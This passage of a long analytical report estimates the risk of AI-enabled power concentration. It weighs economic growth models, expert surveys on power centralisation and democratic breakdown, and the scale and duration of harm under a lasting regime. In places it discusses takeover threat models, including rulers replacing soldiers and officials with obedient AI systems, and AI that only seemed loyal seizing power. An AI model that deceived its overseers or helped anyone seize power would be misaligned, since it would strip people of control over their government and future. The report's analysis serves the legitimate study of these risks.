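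The United States has about 25% of world output, so the other countries would form a larger bloc if they traded with one another. To pull away despite such trade, a country or alliance needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already exceed that. Davidson thinks the United States could get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison has to be between American output and the rest of the world's. Raising that ratio eightfold gives a share of 73%.)

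Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Rivals can copy inventions, buy products and take them apart, or steal secrets. American AI companies would also earn more by selling their services to foreign factories than by withholding them. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had already carried out a coup might make that effort. A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. RAND, a research organisation, treats whether the technology spreads or the leader becomes lastingly entrenched as the central question about early leads in advanced AI.

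The spread of AI does not guarantee equality either. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a simple model in which slower adoption of AI leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would be without the delay. The same delay produces a larger gap when growth is faster. A country five years behind the leader has 14% less output if both grow at 3% a year, but 73% less if both grow at 30%.

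The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which separated rich countries from poor ones. It also describes the administration's work towards American dominance in AI.

Davidson also considers a single company. In his generous example, it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. At his estimate of one doubling a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He called the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and later judged it more plausible because he decided the analysis should start from more advanced AI.

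None of these models gives a probability. A dominant country is also not necessarily an oligarchy. If its voters still control its government, power has shifted between nations but not to a small group.

### From wealth to rule

Economic concentration is easy to measure, but the measures count different things. The richest tenth of American households number more than 13 million, too many to be oligarchs. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) is more concerned with the richest 0.0002%, a few hundred people or households. He believes that wealth at the top is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. The top tenth own a smaller share of wealth than they did in the late 1930s. Both can be true, because a few enormous fortunes can grow at the expense of other wealthy families.

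The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage share. Three firms with 22% each contribute 1,452 points. If one had 50% and the other two had 8% each, they would contribute 2,628, even with the same combined share. The index is useful for spotting a dominant firm, but it doesn't measure whether the product confers power. Carrot growing, for example, is concentrated but probably confers little power. Trammell and Patel mention that two companies grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots.

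Shares of computing power are a more relevant measure for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of it, as Stead and Hobbs reported, but the three companies rent much of their capacity to others. The owner of a data centre and the company training a model there both have some control, and no index measures how much each has.

Krugman thinks wealth and policy influence each other, since low taxes on capital and weak competition law help create large fortunes, which then help preserve those policies. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who fears that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media, and thinks some technology billionaires have now done all three.

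Political scientists have tried to measure this influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After controlling for the preferences of interest groups and people at the 90th percentile of income, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect on whether a change happened. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the rest.

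These studies concern well-off people, and billionaires may have much more influence. They also measure success within a working democracy, where losers can vote again. Nobody has estimated how much the chance of permanent minority rule rises when the richest tenth's share of wealth goes from 71% to 80%. The United States was about that unequal in the 1930s and remained a democracy, which suggests that this level of inequality doesn't end democracy by itself. But employers and armies still needed ordinary people then, and full automation would remove that protection.

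Trammell and Patel answer that people who can cause destruction can have power even if nobody needs their work. They hope societies could deliberately share out enough of this power to give everyone a say. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects, expecting humans' share of the capacity for violence to vanish along with their share of capital, and Zvi Mowshowitz endorses his objection. Kulveit seems right if loyal machines make up the armed forces, and that condition comes from the models of coups, not from economics.

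### Taxes, competition and open models

A government could offset much of the drift through taxation. In the earlier example, the top tenth's share of income rose from 46% to 54%. A 20% tax on all capital income, with the revenue shared equally among households, would reduce that share to 47% if nobody changed their behaviour.

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would lower wages, because investors who require a fixed after-tax return would build less capital until pre-tax returns rose enough to provide it. Global tax coordination would stop them moving capital abroad but would not make them save. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth but think it is worthwhile, and they worry more about capital moving abroad. If interest is 5% a year, an investor who redirects only new investment needs about a decade to have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax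 one. At 100% interest, this takes one year.

Taxes on wages will be no substitute. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, labour matters less but humans still consume most resources, which shrinks the base for taxes on wages. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, which shrinks the base for taxes on what people buy. Mowshowitz points out that in a world this rich, even a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. That would prevent poverty, but it would not give people back any power over the AI owners they depend on for an allowance.

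Competition among AI companies limits what any one of them can do, especially if none is far ahead. It does less for workers, because lower AI prices may shift the profits to chipmakers or to the firms that use AI, which also belong to owners of capital. Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread access further, but running them at scale still takes expensive hardware. They therefore protect better against a monopoly on AI than against unequal wealth.

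A complete estimate would need the probability of rapid AI progress, then the chances that a few owners come to dominate the economy, that they disempower the majority, and that their position becomes permanent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 at 14%. The models of income and wealth are relevant to the second step but don't give it a probability, and the last two steps have no estimates. If a forecaster put each of the last three probabilities anywhere between 10% and 50%, the product of all four would range from 0.014% to 1.75%, a 125-fold spread. A forecast for 2050 would also have to include rapid progress that arrives after 2030.

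## What have expert panels estimated?

When history and economic models don't provide a probability, analysts can ask people who study AI what they expect. Expert elicitation does this with a structured procedure, which makes the answers easier to compare and combine. Several panels have answered closely related questions since 2023, but none of those discussed here has forecast extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it.

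### Reducing group pressure

In an ordinary meeting, the first person to speak can sway the rest, and junior people may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. The group's average estimate then reflects fewer independent judgements than there are members. But if nobody exchanges views, members can't correct each other's misunderstandings or share what they know.

In a Delphi study, experts exchange reasons anonymously. Each expert answers alone and can explain the answer in writing. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, and let each expert revise. Anonymity lets experts change their minds without losing face, or keep their answers without having to defend them to a more famous colleague.

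The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more conversation than a Delphi study. Experts first look into the question and answer privately, usually giving a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess. They then see each other's anonymised answers and discuss the evidence with a facilitator, who tries to draw out the quieter members. Finally, each expert gives a second private answer, without having to agree with the group, and the organisers average these answers. Open discussion makes it easier than written comments do to discover that two people have understood a question differently, but it also gives a confident speaker more influence.

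Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw the panel's anonymous comments and histograms of its ratings, along with a summary of them. An AI model wrote the summary in the example the researchers publish.

This design removes the pressure to defer to high-status colleagues, but experts may still feel pressure to agree with the majority, because a histogram shows them where it stands. The survey software may instead have encouraged experts to keep their earlier answers, because it filled them in automatically to save time. The researchers have published their data, so others can check how much the answers changed between rounds. Experts may have had less chance to revise their severity estimates than the rest. The supplement's example of feedback on severity covers only the third round, whereas its example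 for vulnerability covers the second and third.

### Who produced the 18%?

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. Some joined through direct invitations, colleagues or professional networks, and others volunteered through a public form. The 826 invitations that could be tracked led to 163 completed surveys. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

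Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Eighty of them claimed expertise in "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so the 18% figure comes from at most 80 people. The table compares this risk with the three that experts rated more severe on average, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The probabilities are for catastrophic harm within five years.

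| Risk | Average severity | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

The order of these four risks means very little, because their average severities differ by 0.02 of a point and the intervals for catastrophic harm overlap heavily.

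Experts estimated that pragmatic measures would reduce the probability of power centralisation by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to deploy unsafe AI). One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. Another pointed out that pragmatic measures address safety, not competition, and that antitrust action is slow. Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether a larger fall means that experts consider a risk easier to reduce or that its probability was higher to begin with.

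The 95% interval, from 12.1% to 24.8%, shows how much the average might vary if the researchers drew another sample of similar experts. Individual answers varied far more. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Half the width of the interval is 6.35 points, or about 1.96 standard errors, which makes the standard error 3.2 points. If all 80 experts answered, the standard deviation of their answers was:

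3.2 × √80 ≈ 29 percentage points

Nobody can answer below zero, so a standard deviation of 29 points around an average of 18% requires some very high answers and many low ones. For example, suppose four in five experts said 5% and the rest said 70%. The average would be 18%, even though no expert gave an answer near it. The standard deviation would be 26 points, and the median, or middle answer, would be 5%.

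Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They list power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement, where there are no historical rates to anchor the estimates. They tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, so the 18% average does not represent a consensus. The panel did reach consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

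The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. This is evidence that concern extends beyond specialists, although about three-quarters of the panel did not choose power centralisation.

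### Why the 18% is not the probability of a coup

This risk category combines concentrated power with unequal benefits, and the experts' written comments show how broadly they interpreted it. Saeri and colleagues publish five excerpts on this risk, chosen partly because they represent patterns across several experts, and none of them describes anyone seizing a government.

One expert pointed to the stock market, where the ten largest companies, by then mostly AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500 index. Another worried that countries in the global south would fall behind those with more computing power. A third thought AI companies might become so rich that they would buy up physical assets such as property and drive up the cost of living. In the response that came closest to a political scenario, the three largest AI companies sold data to a government that used it for surveillance.

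In the remaining excerpt, the writer explains their probability of severe harm, the level below catastrophic. They write that established companies might use their control of computing power and distribution to crush new AI developers, and that investors could lose between $100 million and $10 billion. This reading is reasonable because the category covers power and resources and the scale includes financial loss, but the scenario has little to do with disempowering a majority of people.

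The experts' answers could also leave out some coups, because the scale rates an authoritarian takeover as severe rather than catastrophic. An expert certain of a coup somewhere by 2030 could have put most of the 100 points on the severe level.

Experts may have counted some of the risk of a coup, such as a president seizing power with a robot army, under other categories. The weapons category covers autonomous weapons, another covers disinformation and surveillance used to manipulate politics, and "dangerous capabilities" includes political strategy and persuasion. Adding the probabilities for these categories would not give the total risk of a coup, because the categories overlap and each includes many other harms. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

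For these reasons, the 18% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of a coup. It doesn't limit the probability of gradual oligarchy either, because a few companies might come to dominate a government without causing any measurable catastrophe by 2030, or AI might cause enormous financial losses without changing who holds political power.

### Will only a few actors control frontier AI?

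Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts the narrower question of how many organisations or countries will be able to build the most advanced AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, 237 of which addressed every section. CFR recruited its own members and members of an international network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 232 people who gave information about themselves, 84% were based in North America.

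CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asked respondents to rate on a slider how concentrated frontier AI would be by 2035, from two or three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens. About 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion.

The 46% is a share of respondents, not the probability that AI will be concentrated, and the slider positions aren't probabilities either. Someone who placed the slider 30% of the way along might have expected a moderate number of developers, or been fairly confident that there would be only two or three. A forecaster therefore can't convert these answers into a probability that any particular number of actors will control frontier AI.

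The answers do show a division. Most respondents chose positions towards one end of the scale or the other, and only 10% chose the middle fifth. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, attribute this to incompatible views of how AI develops.

One group expects progress to keep depending on larger models, more data and more computing power, which would keep costs high and the number of developers small. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make frontier AI cheap enough for many more developers to build.

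The 54% majority for diffusion also depends on the age of the sample. Among respondents aged 65 and over, the largest age group, 32% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The two younger groups combined had a 57% majority for concentration, so a younger sample would probably have reversed the overall result. However, each age group had only 64 to 95 people, and younger experts are not necessarily right.

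CFR also asked what would change respondents' minds. More than 60% said that nationalising a leading AI company would concentrate capabilities, and more than 65% said that a major open-source release would spread them. Surprisingly, 43% thought a binding international treaty would increase concentration, perhaps because they imagined something like a nuclear arms agreement that limits how many countries have the technology.

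Concentrated capabilities cover only part of the acquisition of power, the first component of Stead and Hobbs's definition. If only three developers could build frontier AI, but all were under effective democratic control, they might disempower nobody. If dozens of states could build it, one group would find it harder to dominate the world, but each state's leaders might still be able to stage a coup by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them.

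Other answers relate more directly to who holds power. Three-quarters of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035, and almost 70% thought AI companies would gain the most. The questionnaire defined leverage as independent economic, political or military power, so an increase could range from better lobbying to a private army. Respondents' main worries also included regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the bodies meant to regulate them.

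In addition, 68% expected the productivity gains from AI to be concentrated. That total combines two answers, concentration among advanced economies and among a small number of private actors. Slightly more than half of respondents appear to have chosen advanced economies. If so, only about one in six chose private actors, an outcome much closer to oligarchy.

### Will large democracies become authoritarian?

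The clearest political forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's annual Democracy Index already rates two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

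The median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay at about two. The other eight, which could become authoritarian, are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The experts' answers changed when they assumed rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least five would be.

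These answers imply a minimum average risk for the eight democracies. A 25% chance of losing at least two and a 5% chance of losing at least three mean that the expected number of losses is at least:

0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55

Dividing by eight gives a minimum average of about 7% per country, which applies if the risks are so closely linked that no country ever becomes authoritarian alone. If the risks were instead equal and independent, each country would need a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian to produce the 25%. The chance of three or more countries becoming authoritarian would then be 6%, close to the median expert's estimate, and the chance of at least one would be 64%.

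| How the eight risks are related | Average risk per country by 2040 | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| No country falls alone | 7% | 0.5% |
| Equal and independent | 12% | 0.9% |

Both yearly rates exceed 0.41%, the upper limit from the rule of three for democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975. The median expert's answers therefore imply that rapid AI progress would make these countries considerably more fragile than the Cold War record suggests, although that record's rich group never included India. The averages reveal little about the United States, because the risk could be concentrated in one or two of the other countries.

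The unconditional forecast is much lower because rapid progress may not happen. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, as economists estimated for a similar scenario in Karger and colleagues' study, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to the overall chance of losing two or more of the eight democracies. Slower progress would also add to that chance, so the total would be higher.

The threshold is strict. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), the index scores countries out of ten and classes those below four as authoritarian. Countries between four and six are "hybrid regimes". A president could weaken the courts and the press enough to meet many definitions of democratic breakdown while the country remained a hybrid regime. Countries also rarely fall into the lowest category. Democracy Without Borders reports that Angola was the only one of the index's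 167 countries to become authoritarian in 2025.

The question doesn't require AI to cause the change, or a small group to keep power permanently. A military coup in Italy carried out without AI would count if the country's score fell far enough. Comparing the rapid-progress forecast with one for slow progress would isolate more of AI's effect. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress strengthens tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

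In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction could prevent misuse by the public, but it could also leave a government or company with capabilities that nobody else has, which is one of Forethought's risk factors. The forecast does not cover how likely anyone would be to abuse that exclusive access.

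The wave's forecasts of physical and financial harm can be roughly compared with the Delphi study. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event occurs, the panel gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which covers events of any cause, including cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

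The Delphi panel's 18% is higher than this, even though it covers only power centralisation and a slightly shorter period. The two studies counted different things, since wealth gradually moving to a few companies is not an event in the usual sense. They also combined answers differently. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect, while Saeri and colleagues report averages. If the Delphi answers were as skewed as the calculation above suggests, their median would be well below 18%, which could explain much of the apparent difference between the panels.

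### Concern and priorities

Other surveys measure how much people worry about power concentration, not how likely they think it is. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts in October 2023. More than half thought that AI boosting authoritarian control deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half thought the same about AI worsening inequality. A researcher might give that answer because they think the outcome is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be terrible. The survey is also three years old, so it is better evidence of how early the worry spread among researchers than of what they believe now.

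In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk. Of these, 43 (73%) wanted their community to put more effort into preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents slightly favoured putting less effort into preventing takeovers by AI systems, although those who thought very capable AI would soon arrive wanted more effort on this.

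The question was about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that respondents considered a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is three times as likely could still want the next dollar to go to preventing human takeovers if far fewer people are working on them. The survey asked for one probability, the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the average 34%, but the question didn't separate disempowerment by AI from disempowerment by other people. Some respondents also interpreted disempowerment as humanity as a whole losing control, which would exclude a human dictator.

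The choice of participants matters here too. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended reading that argued for more work on human takeovers. The organisers accepted that the sample leaned towards people worried about existential risk, but replied that many participants had probably formed their views, or completed the survey, before seeing the reading. Whether or not the reading influenced them, the 73% reflects the priorities of one influential community.

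### The estimates side by side

Percentages in the last column are probabilities unless the table describes them as shares of respondents.

| Event | Horizon | Panel | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from power centralisation and unfair distribution, business as usual | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues, up to 80 experts on this risk | Delphi, average | 18.0% |
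| The same, with pragmatic measures | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues, up to 80 experts on this risk | Delphi, average | 11% |
| Frontier AI concentrated among a few actors | By 2035 | Brandt and Segal, foreign policy experts | Slider | 46% of respondents |
| Non-state actors gain leverage over states | By 2035 | Brandt and Segal, foreign policy experts | Rating scale | 75% of respondents |
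| At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian, given rapid AI progress | By 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Forecasting survey, median | About 25% |
| At least five of the ten, given rapid AI progress | By 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | Forecasting survey, median | 5% |
| Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 59 AI safety leaders | Single survey, median | 25% |
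| AI boosting authoritarian control deserves substantial or extreme concern | Not a forecast | Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, AI researchers in 2023 | Single survey | More than half of respondents |

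## How large would the harm be?

An estimate of risk needs a measure of how bad the event would be, as well as its probability. Deaths are the simplest to count, but they leave out the harm to people who survive a dictatorship, and most people who live under one do. Money covers more kinds of loss, but a country can stop holding elections without its income falling. Violations of rights are hard to add up. Analysts can also estimate how much worse people's lives become each year, and for how many years, or compare the whole future under the new rulers with the future people would otherwise have had.

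### The Delphi panel's scale

Saeri and colleagues put several of these measures side by side in one scale so that experts could judge 24 risks on the same five levels. Three of its ten columns matter most here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
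| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

All entries in a row count as equally severe, so a $200 million loss is rated as severe as the end of a democracy. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the loss that qualifies as catastrophic.

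The researchers know that the scale's rows are uneven. They raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, which left a $50 billion loss without a level. They also suspect that lock-in belongs closer to 100 million deaths, which is a more serious problem. They think fixing the scale properly would take a separate Delphi study.

### Moving lock-in up the scale

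Power centralisation has an average severity of 3.47, just behind three risks at 3.49, and an 18% probability of catastrophic harm. Suppose the scale had a sixth level for lock-in and for anything that kills more than 100 million people. If a share f of the 18% refers to lock-in, moving that share up one level would raise the average by 0.18 × f. Power centralisation would then rank first if f were more than about a ninth and the other risks' averages stayed the same.

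Extreme outcomes probably wouldn't raise power centralisation's average to the level of other risks, because those risks have extreme outcomes too. If 30% of the catastrophic probability for dangerous capabilities also moved to level 6, that risk's average would rise to 3.55, and f would have to be 47% for power centralisation to match that average.

Averaging the levels also treats each step as the same size, when level 6 would be a hundred times worse than level 5 in deaths. Counting in deaths makes a much bigger difference. On the original scale, with every catastrophe worth one million deaths, power centralisation has an expected harm of 180,000 deaths and dangerous capabilities 215,000. If a tenth of the 18% is lock-in, and lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the expected harm of power centralisation becomes:

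0.018 × 100 million + 0.162 × 1 million = 1.96 million

Power concentration now leads by a factor of nine in expected deaths. But the two risks would be equal again if just one-thousandth of the catastrophic probability for dangerous capabilities referred to human extinction, with eight billion deaths. The experts were not asked to divide their answers this way, so the survey cannot show which risk should come first.

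### People, loss and duration

A fixed scale leaves out how long the harm lasts. A simple formula includes it:

harm = people affected × loss per person-year × duration

The loss per person-year is the share of a good year of life that each person loses for every year of the regime. If 340 million Americans each lost a tenth of a good year annually for ten years, the total would be 340 million life-years. At 40 lost years per death, that is equivalent to 8.5 million deaths. This is well above the catastrophic threshold, but the scale classes a takeover as only severe. If the loss were 1% instead, the total would be equivalent to 850,000 deaths, and the severe rating would be about right.

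Duration is the hardest of the three factors to estimate and can easily dominate the result. Suppose a new regime has a 90% chance of lasting 10 years and a 10% chance of lasting 1,000. Its expected duration is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 years

The unlikely case contributes 100 of the 109 years. A forecaster who used only the most likely duration would understate the expected harm by a factor of 11.

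Past dictatorships give almost no support for the 10% chance of a regime lasting 1,000 years. The dictatorships in Przeworski and Limongi's data became democracies at a rate of 2.06% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a dictatorship would have about a one in a billion chance of surviving for 1,000 years. A 10% chance would require a constant rate of about 0.23% a year, a ninth as high. Most of the expected harm in this example therefore depends on the argument that AI would make regimes far more durable than any in the record.

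The factors also tend to rise together. A regime that lasts 1,000 years has probably dealt with its foreign enemies, so it may rule eight billion people instead of 340 million. With a loss of a tenth in both cases, the expected harm is 80 billion life-years. Averaging the number of people and the duration separately before multiplying would give only 12 billion.

### What autocracy has cost so far

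The loss per person-year under past autocracies varies enormously. At the extreme, the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, according to 80,000 Hours. If each victim lost 40 years of life, the average loss was ten years per Cambodian, or about 2.5 years for each year of the regime. The loss per person-year can exceed one year because victims also lose the years they would have lived after the regime fell.

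Famine can do comparable damage even when no one intends to kill. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, killed perhaps 30 million people out of about 650 million, although estimates range from roughly 15 million to 55 million. Thirty million deaths would be a loss of about 0.6 per person-year. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines, because governments that ignore them risk losing elections.

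Most autocracies harm their people far less. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) estimated that becoming democratic raises a country's output per person by about 20% after 25 years, though earlier studies often found no clear effect. Bollyky and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, rose about 3% more over ten years in countries that became democratic than in those that did not.

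If democracy's effect on growth worked in reverse, a lasting American autocracy would eventually reduce national output by about a sixth, or around $5 trillion a year in today's economy. Each year's loss would be fifty times the catastrophic threshold, even if nobody died. But the estimate comes mostly from poorer countries gaining democracy, and nobody knows whether a rich country losing it would be affected as much.

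Advanced AI makes all these figures less reliable. An economy run by machines might grow quickly under any ruler, in which case output would be a poor measure of how ordinary people live. Most past coups also replaced governments that were already bad. Davidson made this point on AXRP and argued that a coup in the United States would be worse than a typical one because Americans have more to lose.

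Very high death rates can't continue for centuries. A regime that kept killing at the Cambodian rate, a quarter of its people every four years, would have only 6% of them left after 40 years, ignoring births. Multiplying that rate by 1,000 years would therefore count deaths that could not happen.

### Better or worse than the past?

80,000 Hours thinks three arguments for expecting a mild regime are worth weighing, but doesn't find them especially convincing. The first is that the regime's leaders would be secure. Autocrats jail and torture opponents partly to stay in power, and 80,000 Hours accepts that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to do this, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. The second is that AI might produce so much wealth that even people without any political power would live better than the richest do today, if their rulers allowed it.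 The third is that those who ended up in charge might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that once machines can replace workers and soldiers, elites lose their reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and may withdraw from the rest of society altogether. People who can't compete with AI may also stop learning skills, which would make them even less useful. Output could shrink instead of booming. In the worst case, an elite that could get everything it wanted more efficiently from robots might see no reason for other people to exist. Carvalho compares this with the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

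He presents this as a tail risk and gives it no probability. It still shows why wealth alone does not settle how large the harm would be, since nobody could make a rich ruler share the wealth.

The two arguments also differ on what kind of person would be in charge. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that a leader who starts with good intentions may abandon them once other people's interests become inconvenient. Someone could take power reluctantly to protect others, but a process that rewards deception and the abuse of office seems more likely to select a different kind of person.

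### Would the regime last?

Many tyrannies have ended, or at least softened, when the tyrant died. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI systems could prevent this, since they would be hard to "kill" and could keep a government on the same course after its founder's death. The ruler would only need to trust the AI systems more than an heir. Strikes might already have stopped being a threat, as might foreign enemies under a world government, so this would remove one of the last ways for the regime to end.

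*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure over the long term. The technology moves easily across borders. A secret police force cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying, and the agents may develop in ways their rulers neither predict nor control. Competition in AI also ties these states to booms and busts in the world economy. If the technology delivers what these states hope for, they will have large numbers of unemployed and angry citizens.

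Some of these weaknesses would matter less in the extreme case. A world government has no borders for hostile AI to cross, and angry citizens threaten the government only if they can act on their anger. The argument about control is stronger, but it doesn't imply that the public would regain power. If AI that only seemed loyal took power for itself, the dictatorship would end without making most people freer.

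Even a very secure regime could decay if its leaders quarrelled or gradually changed their goals. With a 0.1% chance of ending each year, it would last 1,000 years on average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than one in 20,000. "Permanent" is therefore a much stronger claim than "longer than any past dictatorship", and arguments about strikes and succession mostly support the weaker claim.

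### What the future could lose

A regime could treat everyone kindly and still do lasting damage if it kept the future from improving. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why. Most people would have no say in decisions that affect them, which many philosophers consider bad in itself. Fewer ways of life might survive. A small group might never question its own moral beliefs, whereas in a more open world at least some people would question theirs, and others could learn from them.

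*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates the last point by imagining that developers had trained powerful AI on the values of the 1960s. Many people at the time would have seen nothing wrong with the result. 80,000 Hours accepts that a ruler who cared about moral questions might bring about more reflection on them than an ordinary future would, but that reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience.

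Analysts can express the harm from a permanent oligarchy as a share of what the future would otherwise be worth. If human extinction loses 100% of that value and a permanent oligarchy loses 50%, preventing the oligarchy is worth half as much as preventing extinction. This ratio is the same whether the future contains billions of people or trillions, as long as both losses last equally long. The 50% is made up for illustration, and careful people could defend anything from a few per cent to more than 100%. The loss could exceed 100% if the future contained so much suffering that it was worse than extinction.

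Some concentration of power might also prevent worse outcomes. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to cut corners on safety, a single world power could not fight a great-power war, and fewer people would have access to tools for making bioweapons. But the struggle to become that sole power could first make war and recklessness more likely. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce other AI risks overall, and notes that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these dangers.

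The price of the trade is easy to calculate if someone supplies the probabilities. Suppose concentrated power would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but lose a share x of the future's value. It breaks even when:

0.95 × (1 − x) = 0.90, so x ≈ 5%

A regime that halved a 10% extinction risk would have to preserve at least 95% of the future's value to be worth having, even ignoring the dangers of establishing it. The case for benevolent concentration therefore depends on either a much higher extinction risk or a remarkably good ruler.

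### Compared with AI takeover

There is more disagreement about whether rule by a few people would be better than rule by AI systems. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking human rule would be worse, though he calls his piece, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note. He finds current AI systems more patient, honest and selfless than people. He argues that developers reward good behaviour in training and can monitor it closely, while evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans.

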